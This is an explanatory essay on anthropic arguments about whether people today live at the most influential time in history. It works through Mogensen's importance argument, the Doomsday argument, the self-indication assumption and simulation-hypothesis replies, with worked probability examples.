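The self-indication assumption can also make people absurdly confident, as Bostrom's presumptuous philosopher shows. She compares a theory that the universe contains a trillion trillion observers with a theory that it contains a trillion times as many. The assumption multiplies her odds on the second theory by a trillion, and she can't use her birth rank to cancel this increase because she doesn't know it.

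Bradley Monton, another philosopher, replied that she can use her location instead. In Mogensen's version of this reply, she knows that, whichever theory is true, exactly one person is here now. Her chance of being that person is a trillion times lower in the larger universe, so the two rules still cancel each other out.

### Mogensen's argument from importance

Mogensen thinks the Doomsday argument fails, but that a similar argument based on our importance may succeed. He defines a person's importance as the largest expected difference they could make to the total value of human history, for better or worse, compared with doing nothing. Importance is close to influence, but it also includes the power to do harm and is based on the person's own evidence instead of ours.

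He assumes that we live in a time of perils and can affect whether humanity survives it, so nobody later will be as important as we are. If humanity survives, we might be in the top 0.01 per cent of people by importance. If it dies out soon, people alive during the dangerous period will make up nearly 10 per cent of everyone who ever lived. Before looking at any evidence, you would think you were far more likely to be in the top 10 per cent than in the top 0.01 per cent.

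Suppose ten billion people live at the decisive time, and that humanity will number 200 billion in a short history or 200 trillion in a long one. Suppose also that ordinary evidence about the dangers gives odds of 1 to 9 for the short history, or a 10 per cent chance. The ten billion are 1 in 20 of all people in the short history and 1 in 20,000 in the long one. Under the self-sampling assumption, finding that you are one of them changes the odds to

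$$\frac{1}{9} \times \frac{1/20}{1/20{,}000} = \frac{1{,}000}{9} \approx 111$$

or about 111 to 1 for the short history. Its probability has risen from 10 per cent to about 99 per cent.

The self-indication assumption seems to cancel this update too. The long history has 1,000 times as many people, so the odds for the short one start at 1 to 9,000. The update multiplies those odds by 1,000, which brings them back to 1 to 9. Both histories have the same ten billion people at the decisive time, so being one of them isn't evidence for either history.

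Mogensen denies that the cancellation works here. He thinks that knowing you are here now has already used up the effect of the self-indication assumption. Your location can be evidence for the short history only if someone occupies it in both histories, so it implies that you live before everyone who exists only in the long history. Your exact birth rank adds nothing to this, which is why he rejects the Doomsday argument.

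But you can know that exactly one person is here now without knowing how important that person is. Mogensen concludes that your importance is new evidence, and that using the self-indication assumption to cancel it would count the assumption twice. If he is right, the odds for the short history are still 111 to 1.

### Whether any update remains

Mogensen's last step seems mistaken on his own assumptions. He assumes that the important people live during the time of perils, whether history is short or long. In the example, you already know from your location that you are one of the first 200 billion people. In both histories, ten billion of these people are important, so your chance of being one of them is 1 in 20. Finding out that you are important therefore isn't evidence for the short history. The factor of 1,000 came from comparing you with everyone in the long history, including trillions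 of later people, though you already know you aren't one of them.

Being important can still be some evidence for a short history if you were unsure when the important people would live. Let *q* be the chance that, in a long history, the decisive time comes among the first 200 billion people. If you know you are one of those people, your chance of being important is 1/20 in the short history and *q*/20 in the long one. Learning that you are important therefore multiplies the odds for the short history by 1/*q*.

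| Chance that the decisive time comes early in a long history (*q*) | Odds for the short history | Probability of the short history |
|---|---|---|
| Certain | 1 to 9 | 10% |
| 1 in 2 | 2 to 9 | 18% |
| 1 in 10 | 10 to 9 | 53% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 111 to 1 | 99% |

A uniform prior gives the last row, because the first 200 billion people are a thousandth of everyone in the long history. Ord's prior, which falls over time, makes *q* much larger. If pre-emption makes early people the most likely to face a decisive event, our apparent influence is at most weak evidence of a short future. It is strong evidence only for someone who would have expected the decisive time to come late.

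### Doubting our power instead

Even if his argument is sound, Mogensen doesn't think we have to conclude that humanity will die out soon. We could instead give up one of the beliefs that make us seem unusual.

One option is to suppose that extinction risk will always be as high as it is now, but this is hardly more hopeful. At a constant risk of 15 per cent per century, humanity has a more than even chance of dying out within 450 years, and a 99 per cent chance within 3,000.

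The risk might also fall for a very long time and then rise again as the universe becomes less hospitable. The stars will stop shining in about 10^14 years, and carbon-based life will become impossible after about 10^40 years. If enough people are alive near the end, the average person may face as much danger as we do. But the people near the end will have far less future left to save, so we would still be unusually important.

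Mogensen leans towards the view that we have almost no power over the long run. We could be living in a time of perils even if political and social systems were too complex for anyone to change the outcome predictably. We would then be like a herd of triceratops watching the asteroid approach. People with so little power are common in a long history, so finding that we are among them would not be evidence that history will be short.

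This works only if we have almost no power to reduce extinction risk. If saving humanity would allow 200 trillion more people to live, someone who could lower the risk by one in a trillion would save 200 lives in expectation. That might be much more than most later people could do. Mogensen recognises that even a tiny effect would make us important, and he isn't sure whether the revised beliefs would make preventing extinction a low priority.

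Doubting our power also leaves us among the first 200 billion people to be born, so this option helps only if something else defeats the original Doomsday argument. It also means drawing conclusions about asteroid defence or arms control from the number of people who might exist, much as the presumptuous philosopher draws conclusions about physics. Evidence about whether those policies work seems a better guide.

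### Why we seem to live so early

In the discussion under *Are we living at the most influential time in history?*, a commenter accepted Ord's point that early times may well be influential but found it suspicious that we are so early. The commenter saw only three possible explanations: we are extremely lucky, we aren't really early, or early people don't have unusual influence. The second could be true if the future is short, or if we live in a computer simulation that later people made of their past.

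A lack of influence is the least helpful of these explanations, because it makes our early position less remarkable without explaining why we are early. A short future would explain it, but the commenter noted that this might not make preventing extinction less valuable. The future might be short only for beings in our reference class, with a vast number of very different beings still to come.

In *Thoughts on whether we're living at the most influential time in history*, the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris (2020) based his reply to MacAskill mainly on how early in history we live. If a trillion trillion people will ever live, the chance that a random person is among the first 100 billion is 1 in 10 trillion. The chance of being among the ten billion who live in the most influential century is 1 in 100 trillion, only ten times lower. Someone who demands extraordinary evidence that we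 are influential should therefore demand almost as much evidence that we are early.

In *The outside-view argument (in response to your first argument)*, a thread under Shlegeris's post, a commenter worked this out with Bayes' rule. For the ten billion most influential people and the 100 billion earliest,

$$P(\text{influential} \mid \text{early}) = \frac{P(\text{early} \mid \text{influential})}{10}$$

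The total number of people drops out of the equation, although the commenter had assumed it was 10^100. If there is an even chance that the most influential people live early, an early person has a 1 in 20 chance of being one of them. The commenter doubted that the probability on the right was any easier to guess than the one on the left. The probability on the right plays the same role as *q* in the table, so the disagreement is again about when influence is likely to peak.

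Shlegeris argued that it is plausible for early people to be influential, if you set aside the fact that we are those people. A small early population is easier to wipe out than one spread across the universe, and a civilisation may have to pass through a time of perils before it becomes safe.

He concluded that MacAskill's argument mainly gives us reason to doubt that we live early in human history, with a vast future ahead. Either the future is not vast, or we live in a simulation, or we are badly confused, perhaps because we are dreaming.

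MacAskill can resist part of this conclusion because he accepts the self-indication assumption. A long history contains just as many early people as a short one, so on that assumption, being early isn't evidence of a short future. But it can be evidence that we live in a simulation, because simulations of early history would add to the number of people who seem to live early.

Shlegeris also gave a reason to expect a short future without counting observers. If this century's extinction risk is typical, evidence about today's risk is also evidence about the risk in every later century. He suggested that nuclear weapons alone might carry an extinction risk of 0.1 per cent per century. If that never changes, humanity will last about 1,000 centuries on average, and its chance of lasting a million centuries is practically zero. He thought it was more reasonable to estimate the length of the future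 from today's risk than to assume a very long future and infer that today's risk is minute, because we know more about today's dangers than about how long humanity will last.

He added that a strong prior against being influential also counts against saving for the future. If investments grow for thousands of years, the earliest investors can do far more good than almost anyone after them. In the 2019 discussion, Shulman likewise said that the prior probability of living in the best century to invest shouldn't be radically different from that of living in the best century to act directly. So someone who dismisses our influence just because it would be exceptional can't assume we have an exceptional chance to invest.

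### Whether we might be living in a simulation

MacAskill had already discussed simulations in *Are we living at the most influential time in history?*. Historians today study the industrial revolution much more than fourth-century Indonesia, and he expected our descendants to be similarly interested in the most influential time. If they can simulate the past in enough detail that the simulated people are conscious, they will probably simulate that time more than any other, so someone who seems to live then is especially likely to be in a simulation.

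Living in a simulation would weaken the case for preventing extinction. A simulated world probably has a short future, since whoever runs it can stop it. Even if the people inside could extend its future, the total amount of experience might stay the same, because the simulators would otherwise run another simulation. MacAskill concluded that seeming influential should not make us much more confident that we are both influential and outside a simulation. But he was reluctant to think that we live in a simulation and preferred more ordinary explanations, such as that the arguments for our influence are weak.

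A commenter showed how the update could work. Before considering whether we seem influential, the commenter gave a probability of 0.1 per cent to our really being at the most influential time, 10 per cent to our living in a simulation, and 1 per cent to there being convincing but mistaken arguments for our influence. If each would be equally likely to make us seem influential, and nothing else would, their probabilities rise about ninefold:

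$$P(\text{simulation} \mid \text{we seem influential}) \approx \frac{0.1}{0.001+0.1+0.01} \approx 0.9$$

The probability that we live at the most influential time rises only to about 0.9 per cent.

The result depends on the 10 per cent starting probability and on the share of simulated people who would seem influential. If only one in 100 did, the probability that we live in a simulation would be about 8 per cent. Mistaken arguments would then be the most likely explanation, at about 83 per cent, which is also the explanation MacAskill prefers.

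Shulman replied that simulations needn't reduce the importance of the people who really live at the most influential time. In his example, those people can influence 10^60 future people, and their descendants simulate their lives 10^50 times. People at a less influential time can influence 10^55 future people, and their descendants simulate them 10^42 times. Almost everyone who seems to live at the most influential time is then in a simulation, but most of the good such people can do still comes from the few who are not.

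MacAskill agreed that we might have reason to act in the same way even if we probably live in a simulation. But he thought the possibility of a simulation could still make the most influential time matter less compared with other times. Someone at that time might be 1,000 times less likely to be outside a simulation than someone at the twentieth most influential time, but not have 1,000 times as much influence.

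With Shulman's own figures, dividing the number of future people by the number of simulations gives an expected influence of 10^10 people for someone who seems to live at the most influential time, and 10^13 for someone at the other time. Someone who considers only the effects of their own choice would therefore expect 1,000 times as much influence at the less influential time.

But another commenter pointed out that nobody would choose this policy in advance for everybody. If a person and all their simulated copies think alike, the unsimulated person will make the same choice as the copies. Choosing well at the most influential time then affects 10^60 people, compared with 10^55 at the other time. The self-indication assumption gives the same ranking even if you count only the effects of your own choice. Under that assumption, you are more likely to be at a time with more simulations, which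 exactly offsets your lower chance of being the unsimulated person there.

Shulman acknowledged that his reply would fail if most of the value in history lay inside simulations. His figures may be closer to this case than they seem. If each of the 10^50 simulations contains ten billion people, there are 10^60 simulated people, as many as the future people whom unsimulated people can influence. Improving the lives of people around us could then matter as much as protecting the long-run future, because our copies in every simulation would also be helping the people around them. If there are far fewer simulated people, most of our expected influence is still outside the simulations.
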